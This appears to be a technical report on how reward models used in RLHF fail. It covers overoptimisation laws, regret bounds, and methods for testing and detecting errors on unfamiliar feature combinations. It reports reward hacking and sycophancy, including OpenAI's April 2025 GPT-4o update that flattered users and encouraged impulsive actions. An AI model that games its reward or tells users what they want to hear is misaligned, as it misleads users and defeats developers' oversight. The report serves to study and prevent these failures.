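In overoptimisation, the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring this takes quality ratings for far more responses than people could read, so in 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled the preference pairs, "proxy" reward models learned from those labels, and the gold model then graded the responses that scored well with the proxies. The gold reward at first rose with roughly the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. Gao and colleagues also varied the number of preference pairs, but did not find a clean law for its effect.

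Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, every possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves at most K nats from the reference and learns from M comparisons can improve the average true reward by at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

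where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The formula combines two limits. A policy restricted to K nats cannot concentrate on good responses enough to gain more than σ√(2K), even if it knows every reward. And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of that many random draws improves very slowly as the number grows. If every response suited every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this second limit by only 37%. Once K passes the second limit, further optimisation has nothing left to gain from the data and may start to exploit errors.

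Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they tried best-of-N with N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward. These peaks followed the square root of log M closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. The fit was slightly worse, with R² of about 0.95 to 0.96, when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so those data mainly rule out faster growth.

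This law is of little use for novel combinations, though, because the theory treats each response's reward as independent. Comparing two responses therefore gives no information about a third, whatever features they share. A real reward model generalises from features, which could make it better than the theory predicts on familiar combinations and worse on new ones. The experiments used real reward models, but averaged over all prompts and responses without separating out new combinations. They also used the gold model to find each peak, which a developer could not do with real users.

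Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give an example of a policy getting worse as training continues. They trained policies to write stories. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a generative reward model chose between them, and the update made the chosen story more likely. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

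One of the reward models, with 4 billion parameters, was trained to reason before giving its verdict. This training raised its agreement with the gold judge on held-out pairs of human-written stories from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy optimised against the trained reward model rose to a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At the same step, the policy optimised against the untrained version was rated 542, so the reward model that was more accurate on the held-out pairs had produced the lower-rated policy.

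Accuracy on a fixed test did not determine which reward model trained the better policy. Reward models that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on the test at every size than those that reasoned first, yet the policies trained against them reached higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. This does not establish that reasoning makes a reward model easier to exploit, because the two types were also trained by different methods. The gold judge was trained by the same method as the non-reasoning models and also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared their mistakes. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The gold judge matched 79% of the Reddit preferences on human stories, but its reliability on stories from a heavily optimised policy is unknown.

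### Low error without low regret

Regret measures how much worse a policy trained on the learned reward performs than one trained on the true reward. Each policy's performance is its true reward minus its KL penalty.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show that a reward model can have a small average error and still cause high regret. The policy can write one good response or any of several bad ones. Suppose the bad responses are truly worth 1 less than the good one, but the reward model scores them 2 higher than the good one, an error of 3. If the reference policy writes bad responses 1% of the time, the mean squared error is 0.01 × 3², or 0.09. Training at β = 0.5 raises their share to 36%, as before, and the regret is about 0.85.

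Making the bad responses rarer helps only a little. If they were one in a million, the mean squared error would be 0.000009, and a developer would be unlikely to find one in an ordinary sample. They would still make up half of the trained policy's output once β fell to about 0.14, compared with about 0.44 if they were 1% of responses. Making them 10,000 times rarer therefore allows only about three times as much optimisation pressure before they reach that share.

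Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that explains this. In the notation used here, it is

regret ≤ (1/2β) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error

The variance comes from the distribution of responses that people labelled. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between a response's probability under an optimised policy and its probability in the labelled distribution. (Strictly, it is the largest ratio for any policy on a path between the trained policy and the ideal one.) In the 1% example, with labels on the reference policy's own responses, the coverage factor is about 36 and the bound is 3.2, nearly four times the actual regret. The bound is loose, but it does indicate a problem that can't be seen from the average error.

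The earlier bound from Tang and colleagues is much tighter here. With a root-mean-square training error of 0.3 and a coverage coefficient of about 3.6, it limits the average reward error under the new policy to 1.08, and the true figure is 1.07. They almost match because all of the error is in one cell.

Tang and colleagues also show that the coefficient is at most the product of two parts, one for changes in the prompts and one for changes in the policy. Suppose a topic made up 5% of the prompts in the preference data but makes up half of them after launch. The prompt coefficient is then about 2.3. Multiplied by the policy's 3.6, this means the average error could reach 8.3 times the training error, even though a developer who checked each change separately could consider both acceptable.

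The full bound on the gap between a policy's measured performance and its true performance has two further terms, one for the sampling error from testing on a limited number of prompts and responses, and one for clipping extreme values in the KL penalty. More test prompts reduce the sampling error but not the reward error, so a developer can measure a new policy's learned reward very precisely without getting any closer to its true quality. The bound is also difficult to apply because its training error is the learned reward's distance from the true reward, which preference labels do not usually reveal.

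More data of the same kind may not help either. If no setting of the reward model's parameters can match human preferences everywhere, training finds the parameters that best fit the responses in the training data, and these may fit a later policy's responses poorly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that RLHF may then miss the best policy even with unlimited data, unless developers relabel or reweight the data as the policy changes.

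The usual response is to collect new labels on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. Dandapanthula and colleagues note that every round requires another batch of annotations and another training run. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that repeated rounds can also leave the policy and the reward model with shared blind spots.

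Dandapanthula and colleagues propose training a policy against the existing reward model, sampling from that policy with extra weight on its less likely outputs, and asking experts to label the results. In their simple example, finding the errors by sampling from the original policy instead takes about 100 times as many labels if bad responses are 1% of its output. The example assumes that a label corrects the reward model's score only for the exact response labelled. A real reward model would probably generalise to similar responses, so the saving could be smaller. The researchers also report that their method reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and on agreement with users, where labelling the original policy's responses did not.

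### Agreement with users who are wrong

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is false. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models favour sycophancy when users suggest wrong answers. Shapira and colleagues studied how this preference in reward models affects which output is chosen.

The prompts were factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's previous answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to correct it. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three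 reward models, and slightly higher when the user had asked "Are you sure?"

Shapira and colleagues then divided the prompts according to which group of responses had scored higher, and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher and rarer on the others. The reward model thus made the system more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority. Averaging over all the prompts would have hidden this difference.

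For training with a KL penalty, they derive the change in the share of agreeing responses as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

p is the share before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses, and Z is the same average over all responses. Shapira and colleagues say that the effect nearly disappears when the original policy has high confidence in the facts, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds only if the reward gap is modest. With p = 1% and a gap of 2 at β = 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.0099, but the formula still gives an increase of about 35 percentage points, to the same 36% as before.

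The formula also shows why comparing average rewards can mislead. In an example adapted from the paper, every correcting response scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Correction therefore has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. If half of the original responses agree with the user, weak optimisation at β = 2 reduces that share to 45%. Strong optimisation at β = 0.5 raises it to 85%, because the few agreeing responses that score 3 come to make up most of the output. A short training run could therefore look safe even if a longer one would make agreement more common.

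These results are better evidence of how optimisation amplifies an error than of how the error arises. Shapira and colleagues attribute the error to annotators who prefer responses that confirm a user's belief. If so, the reward model has learned their preference correctly, and the labels are at fault. The same error could also arise if the training data lacked a combination of features. Without pairs that compare an agreeing response with a correcting one when the user is mistaken, the reward model would have to extrapolate from other comparisons to judge which is better. The study did not examine the reward models' training data, so it cannot distinguish between these causes.

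The two instructions may also have produced different styles of writing, such as warmer or more assertive responses, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. The best-of-N test is less open to this objection because its responses came from a model without those instructions. The researchers also compared two published versions of one language model, and the version trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version it started from. This result is consistent with the theory, but it comes from only one pair of models.

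Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that would stop training from increasing such agreement. In the 1% example, the penalty would be 2, which exactly cancels the reward advantage. They have not tested this correction in training. The penalty requires a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and a policy trained against the detector could learn to exploit its mistakes too.

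### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

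OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's developers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate the result before launch. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

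In an early assessment, OpenAI says the changes may together have made the model sycophantic. It believes they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The combined changes can behave very differently from each change alone, even if they don't interact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that flattery originally lowers a response's reward by 3 points, that each of three changes reduces that penalty by 1.2 points, and that their effects add up. If 10% of the reference policy's responses are flattering and β is 0.5, ideal training gives these results.

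| Changes included | Reward for flattery | Flattering responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 0.03% |
| One | −1.8 | 0.3% |
| Two | −0.6 | 3% |
| All three | +0.6 | 27% |

A small test of any one change would probably miss the rise in flattery from 0.03% to 0.3% of responses. All three changes together produce flattery in more than a quarter of responses, because adding the rewards multiplies the odds. The GPT-4o case is therefore weak evidence that a reward model misjudged a new combination of features. An ordinary sum of reward signals, each slightly over-rewarding flattery, could have had the same result. Similarly, a penalty for long answers can reward overconfident ones.

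OpenAI also tested the combined model, so testing the changes separately does not fully explain the failure either. The model generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users in a live trial seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required for launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the other results. The live trial relied partly on the same kind of user approval that the new reward signal was training the model to seek, so a model could have passed because it was more sycophantic.

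OpenAI established that the released model was noticeably more sycophantic, that training had included the new thumbs-up signal, and that its checks failed to stop the launch. Its explanation of the cause is a judgement by people with access to the training data and reward signals. But the account does not give the signals' weights or the results of retraining the model without each change, so readers cannot tell how much each change contributed. The thumbs-up signal may have learned to reward agreement in casual conversations and then carried that over to more serious ones, such as those about a user's mental health, but this is a further inference that the account neither supports nor rules out.

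Outside researchers can rarely settle such questions, because companies seldom let them test production reward models. Shapira and colleagues used small public reward models, and note that deployed systems often rely on much larger ones, some proprietary. Their finding that reward models favoured agreement on 30% to 40% of prompts may therefore not hold for ChatGPT or any other product.

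## How can the errors be measured before deployment?

OpenAI missed GPT-4o's sycophancy before launch partly because none of its launch checks tracked it. Errors on new combinations of features are even easier to miss, because developers often test a reward model on a random sample of the data they collected for training. If those data contain no confident wrong answers, the test won't either. To measure these errors, developers have to deliberately create test examples that contain the new combinations.

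### Leaving out a cell

Suppose a developer wants to know how a reward model would score confident wrong answers if its training data had none. They collect preference pairs covering all four combinations of confidence and correctness, then train two reward models. They train one only on pairs without a confident wrong answer, and the other on the same number of pairs drawn from the full set. Both training sets contain many confident answers and many wrong ones. The developer then tests both models on new pairs and might get these invented accuracies.

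| Test pairs | Cell left out of training | Cell included |
|---|---|---|
| With a confident wrong answer | 58% | 86% |
| Without one | 91% | 92% |

The 58% alone doesn't measure the effect of the missing combination, because any reward model might struggle to spot errors in confident prose. The second model was trained on data that include confident answers with errors, so its accuracy shows how much of the difficulty remains. Leaving those answers out of training lowers accuracy by 28 points on the pairs that contain them and by 1 point on the others, so about 27 points of the drop come from the missing combination.

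The familiar and unfamiliar test pairs should otherwise match, with the same prompts, similar lengths and the same writers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models slightly favoured text from the language model they were built on. If that model had written all the confident answers, the test would partly measure that preference. The paper also found that reward models had more difficulty detecting natural mistakes than mistakes a language model had inserted on instruction, so a test made from inserted mistakes may overstate how well they detect natural ones.

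If a developer leaves confident wrong answers out of a two-by-two grid of tone and correctness, every confident answer in training is right. The model can then learn to treat confidence as a sign of quality, and the test can't distinguish this from a missed interaction between tone and correctness. A larger grid helps. With four tones and four kinds of mistake, a developer can leave out a different tone for each kind of mistake, and every tone still appears in training with right answers and the other three kinds of mistake.

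### Measuring how new the combinations are

Preference data vary in dozens of ways, so it is hard to choose by hand which feature combinations to leave out of training. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, developed a way to measure how well a split between training and test data isolates the effect of recombining familiar parts. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds; for a reward model, the atoms would be feature values. A good split has nearly the same distribution of atoms in training and test data but very different distributions of compounds.

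They measure the similarity of two distributions with the Chernoff coefficient:

C = Σ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of item k in training, qₖ is its share in testing, and the divergence is 1 − C. A divergence of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no items in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

This small example leaves confident wrong answers out of training.

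| | Share of training | Share of test |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged right | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Confident right | 1/3 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong | 1/3 | 0 |
| Confident wrong | 0 | 1/3 |

In both sets, a third of the answers are confident and a third are wrong, so the atom divergence is 0. The only compound in both sets is the hedged right answer, so C is (1/3)^0.1 × (2/3)^0.9, or about 0.62, and the compound divergence is 0.38. A test containing only confident wrong answers would have a compound divergence of 1, but its atom divergence would be 0.42, so a low score could come partly from the change in how often each familiar value appears.

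The small α makes the measure depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, rather than on how often, as a test of recombination should. If 1% of the training answers were confident and wrong, the compound divergence would fall from 0.38 to about 0.14. With α at 0.5, it would fall only from 0.53 to 0.47.

Keysers and colleagues applied this to 239,357 questions, each paired with a database query that answers it. Fixed rules had generated the questions, so the researchers knew every atom and compound in them. Their algorithm built the training and test sets one example at a time, holding the atom divergence to about 0.02 while pushing the compound divergence to about 0.7. Three kinds of neural network translated 97% to 99% of questions correctly after a random split, but only 15% to 19% after these splits. Across many splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of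 the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for only 11% to 22%.

Those networks had no pretraining. The Llama and Qwen models that Fu and Liu fine-tuned averaged about 80% on a benchmark of this kind, so we can infer little about current language models from the 2019 figures. The measure is still useful, and *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) applies it to the analysis of sentence structure.

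*Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (2021) appears to be the closest existing work to a reward-model test. In it, a model judges whether a database query correctly translates a question. The wrong queries are other networks' top predictions, because a model could reject obviously wrong ones without recombining familiar features. This is a yes-or-no judgement with a known answer, though, and it is unclear whether anyone has split human preference data in the same way. Ordinary responses do not come with a record of the rules that produced them, so a developer would first have to list and label their features. The divergence would not account for any feature missing from the list.

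### Average accuracy and the worst cell

If a reward model is 99% accurate on 96% of test cases and 0% accurate on the other 4%, its overall accuracy is 0.96 × 99%, or about 95%. A developer who saw only the average would probably be pleased, but a policy trained against the model could learn to produce the responses in that 4%.

A reward model's accuracy can vary widely between the categories that make up its published average. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of the models listed in the RewardBench 2 paper, at 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers but 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as not using the letter u. Each category also contains many combinations of features, and the model could score much lower on some of them than on the category as a whole.

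Worst-cell accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any cell. It needs far more data than an average because every cell needs its own sample. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus m, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the accuracy. At 90% accuracy, a margin of 3 points takes about 384 pairs per cell and a margin of 5 points takes about 138. The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts, so the 66.3% has a margin of about 7 points. If a cell makes up 4% of the available data, a developer would have to draw about 9,600 random pairs to get 384 from that cell. Writing pairs for it directly is usually cheaper.

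A cell with no observed errors may still contain some. To be 95% confident that the error rate in a cell is below 1%, a developer must test about 300 pairs and find no errors.

Searching for the worst cell also exaggerates how bad it is. Suppose a reward model is exactly 90% accurate in each of 64 cells, and the developer tests 100 pairs per cell. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 82%. The developer can avoid this by finding the worst cell with half of the data and measuring its accuracy with the other half.

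### Covering every pair of values

At 384 pairs per cell, a complete test of 20 yes-or-no features would need about 400 million pairs. Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings, and they often use covering arrays to handle it. A pairwise covering array is a short list of tests in which every combination of values for any two features appears at least once. For three features with two values each, four tests are enough.

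| Test | Tone | Correctness | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hedged | Right | Cooking |
| 2 | Hedged | Wrong | Medicine |
| 3 | Confident | Right | Medicine |
| 4 | Confident | Wrong | Cooking |

Tests can be chosen so that every two yes-or-no features appear together in all four possible pairs of values. The number of tests this saves, compared with testing every combination of all the features, grows quickly with the number of features. For 20 features, eight tests can cover all 760 pairs of values.

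The array above leaves out four of the eight full combinations, including confident wrong answers about medicine. If a reward model penalises confident mistakes about cooking but fails to penalise them about medicine, all four tests could pass. This error is a three-way interaction between confidence, correctness and topic. A stronger array covers every set of three values, but here that would mean testing all eight combinations. With more features, it could still miss a four-way interaction.

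Covering arrays are also harder to use with reward models than with software. A program with a faulty pair of settings will often fail every time, so one test can find the fault. A reward model may misjudge only some of the answers in a cell, so each line of the array needs hundreds of pairs of answers. Eight lines would need about 3,000, which is still feasible. But a failed line doesn't identify the cause, because with 20 features each line contains 190 pairs of feature values. One feature can also hide another's effect, for instance if a penalty for length cancels a bonus for confidence.

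### Rewriting one feature at a time

A developer can test whether a feature is responsible for an error by changing it and seeing how the score changes. Comparing existing responses with and without the feature is unreliable. If the negative reviews in a dataset contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will appear to penalize negative reviews.

Counterfactual testing avoids this by having a language model rewrite each response so that only one feature changes. But language models tend to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) report in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change.

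In one example, a reward model scored a misspelt film review that began with a vowel at −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. This comparison alone would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2 points.

RATE's remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions had correct spelling, so the difference between them, which was 0, no longer included the effect of the typos. For a response that originally has the feature, the estimate is

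score of the second rewrite − score of the first rewrite

and for a response that lacks the feature, the order is reversed. RATE averages these differences over the dataset.

Reber and colleagues then took reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to a growing share of their words, leaving the other reviews unchanged. A review's first letter should barely affect its score. The double-rewrite estimate of that effect stayed near zero, while the estimates from single rewrites and raw comparisons became increasingly wrong. On public reward models, raw comparisons also gave much larger effects for length than RATE did, so some reported length bias may come from the test data. These results are a reason for some caution about Fein and colleagues' length test, in which only the correct answers went through an extra rewrite. Any other changes the rewriter made would count towards the measured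 effect of length.

The proof that RATE works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whatever the values of the other features. The second assumption rules out some of the interactions this report is about. For example, if a reward model deducts more for typos in confident answers than in hedged ones, RATE will measure the effect of confidence in text without typos and may get it wrong for text with them.

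RATE also reports an average effect, which can hide an interaction. In the earlier example, confidence adds 1 to the value of a right answer and subtracts 3 from the value of a wrong one. If 80% of the answers are right, the average effect is only +0.2, and a developer might conclude that confidence hardly matters. Estimating the effect separately for right and wrong answers would give +1 and −3 for a reward model that matched people's values, and +1 and +1 for one that scored each feature separately and added the scores.

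Separate estimates also require someone to verify the correctness of every version. A language model that is asked to make a wrong answer sound more confident may quietly correct it. Both rewrites would then be right, and the developer would record the result of the double comparison as the effect of confidence on wrong answers when it actually measured the effect on right ones. This mistake would make a real interaction look smaller or absent.

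The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. But nobody has an objective standard for a good rewrite, so researchers judge them by reading samples. Developers also cannot predict how a policy will behave just from knowing how sensitive the reward model used to train it is to a feature.

### Does a better score mean a better policy?

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with their usefulness in practice. In RewardBench 2, a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers first had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT (best-of-16 sampling). The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

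They also trained that language model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The table shows five of the 17.

| Starting model for the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
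| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the first row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and chose the best answers, but PPO against it barely improved the policy. The reward model in the fourth row scored 23 points lower, but PPO against it produced a policy almost 6 points better. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to lineage. PPO worked best when the reward model came from the same family as the policy and was trained on similar prompts. Nine reward models met both conditions and were not trained on reversed preferences. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, yet the resulting policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

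Across all 17 reward models, these scores correlate with policy quality at about 0.72. Three of those models were deliberately bad, and without them the correlation is about −0.72, because the mismatched reward models scored well on the benchmark but trained worse policies. The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but it did not help choose among reasonable ones.

Other benchmarks have produced mostly weak correlations.

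| Benchmark | Use of the reward model | Number of reward models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | PPO | 17 | 0.72 |
| RewardBench 2, without the three bad models | PPO | 14 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | PPO | 4 | 0.55 |
| Personalized RewardBench | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 (ranks) |
| Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 6 | 0.37 (ranks) |

Ma and colleagues describe the Personalized RewardBench results as a strong correlation and argue that the benchmark's rankings are reliable because each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs. This makes each accuracy fairly precise, but the correlation is calculated from only six reward models, so a rank correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlate negatively with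 results after RLHF.

Best-of-N may be easier to predict than PPO because the reward model only ranks answers that the policy already generates, which is close to what a benchmark tests. Even the PPO results above may be too optimistic, because Malik and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each run, so the scores would not show any later decline from overoptimisation.

Some mistakes also matter much more than others during training, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a reward error can help. In the simplest version of their theory, a response's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy gives 30% probability to a mediocre response with a true reward of 0.5, 1% to an excellent one with a reward of 1, and the rest to responses with a reward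 of 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the mediocre response's probability grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.34 and the excellent one's at 0.01 × 0.84. The mediocre response's probability therefore grows about 12 times as fast, and training can stall around that response for a long time.

If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre response at 0, training would make that response less likely and the excellent one dominant. An accuracy test would still count the low score as a mistake because it does not rank the mediocre response above a worthless one.

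Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on very unlikely responses have almost no effect on training for a limited time. This is consistent with the previous section's example, in which bad responses that began as one in a million came to make up half of the output, because that calculation describes where training would ideally end. A policy that almost never writes a response may take a very long time to reach that point. This protection from errors weakens exponentially as training continues, so a reward model that is safe for a short run may not be safe for a long one.

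Shang and colleagues used their theory to give some ranking mistakes more weight than others. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted accuracies usually predicted results after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but some correlations were still weak.

For generative reward models, it may help to check the written reasoning as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) reports that verdict accuracy was a weak predictor of policy performance, while a score that also accounted for the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 on the HelpSteer3 benchmark. Checking the reasoning would plausibly help with new combinations, because a reward model that reaches the right verdict through a shortcut may fail once the shortcut stops working, but a single high correlation does not establish that it helps.

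None of these studies measured whether accuracy on left-out cells predicts how a policy behaves in those cells. As with a reward model, a policy's average over nine tasks could stay the same while the policy got worse at one combination of features. A proof discussed two sections later also shows that no fixed test set can certify that a bias has been removed. Developers therefore need to test the trained policy as well, with enough prompts in each important cell to detect a change.

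Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Because the new reward model starts from a different language model, it may score missing combinations differently, so the developer would have to repeat the left-out-cell test on it.

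## Can a system recognise an unfamiliar combination while it is running?

A reward model that passes every test before release will still have to score combinations of features that nobody thought to test. These combinations would do less harm if the system could detect them as they arrived and treat their scores with caution.

### Every feature looks ordinary by itself

Suppose half of the answers in a reward model's training data are confident and right, and the other half are hedged and wrong. A simple detector might flag any answer with a feature value that appears in less than 1% of the training data. It would not flag a confident wrong answer, because confident answers and wrong answers each make up half of the data, even though no answer in the data is both.

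A detector that flagged every new combination of values would catch this answer, but when there are many features, almost every answer is a new combination. A reward model can still score many of these correctly, so flagging them all would be useless. A good detector would flag an answer only when the training data leave its score in doubt. It would also have to work without a list of features, because answers don't come with labels such as "confident" and "wrong".

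### Disagreement among reward models

The most common approach is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and check whether they agree. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, uses the average of the models' scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 have the same average as scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first set and 0.1 for the second.

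Preference data don't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores, so two models can predict all the same preferences and still give very different scores. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* therefore include a training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The researchers compared two kinds of ensemble with a Bayesian method, described below, and a method that repeatedly switches off random parts of a single model and measures how much its score changes. They trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench. No method was best in every setting. The starting model mattered greatly, and methods that kept the language model frozen worked much better when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

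RewardBench does not isolate new combinations. The methods' upper and lower limits on preference probabilities had an average error below 0.01, but this average, like average accuracy, could hide a failure on a rare combination.

### Why an ensemble can be wrong together

As with the value estimators in the egg example, an ensemble gives no warning if all its members add up the parts in the same way. Three such models might score a confident wrong answer at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 when its true value is −3. The apparent uncertainty would be only 0.1. Training each model on a different random sample of the preference pairs would not help, because none of the samples would contain a confident wrong answer.

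*Helping or Herding?* tested whether separate pretraining makes ensembles more diverse. The researchers pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They compared two kinds of five-model ensemble, one whose members shared a pretraining run and one whose members were pretrained separately. In one test, the reward models picked the best of several summaries of each Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with unselected ones. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble.

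Separate pretraining helped but did not prevent shared errors. When the researchers trained a chat assistant against the more diverse ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. In a summarisation task, summaries roughly doubled in length. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained against the individual reward models showed the same tendencies, so averaging the scores could not correct them.

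These tests involved a general shift in the policy's outputs, and lists were already in the training data, but the results do show how an ensemble can miss an error. The researchers explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same way.

### Bayesian uncertainty

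A Bayesian reward model starts with a range of plausible weights and narrows it as data arrive. *RewardUQ* applies this to the final layer, which turns a representation z into a score. The uncertainty of that score is

√(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where H adds up how the two responses differed in each training pair, plus a constant λ that represents the initial uncertainty. The result is small for differences that appeared often in training and stays large for differences that never appeared.

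Suppose the representation has one number for confidence and one for wrongness, both measured relative to a hedged right answer. If 1,000 training pairs differ only in confidence, another 1,000 differ only in correctness, and λ is 1, the uncertainty for a confident wrong answer is √(2/1001), or about 0.045. The uncertainty is this small even though the model predicts a tie with the hedged right answer and the true gap is 4.

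If the representation also has a third number, which is 1 only when an answer is both confident and wrong, the uncertainty rises to about 1.0. This happens because the two answers in each training pair never differ in this number, so more data of the same kind can't reduce the uncertainty. The method can therefore detect the missing combination, but only if the representation has a separate number for it.

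Uncertainty about a score can also come from disagreement between people, which more labels would not remove. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, distinguishes reward models that predict this disagreement from Bayesian ones that represent their own lack of knowledge. Only the second kind of uncertainty should rise because a combination is missing from the data. If annotators always agreed about the combinations in the data, a model that learned only their level of disagreement might also predict agreement about a missing one, such as a confident wrong answer.

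*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a range for each reward, then uses held-out examples to adjust the width of the ranges. This method, called conformal prediction, makes the ranges contain the correct value as often as intended on inputs like the held-out ones, and the paper proves a guarantee of this kind. But if the held-out examples, like the training data, lack confident wrong answers, they can't show that the range for those answers is too narrow.

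### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to measure how far an input lies from familiar ones in the reward model's internal representation. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model that avoids the zero-point problem by taking two responses together and predicting which is better. The model's final layer approximates a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to training examples and becomes less certain as that similarity falls.

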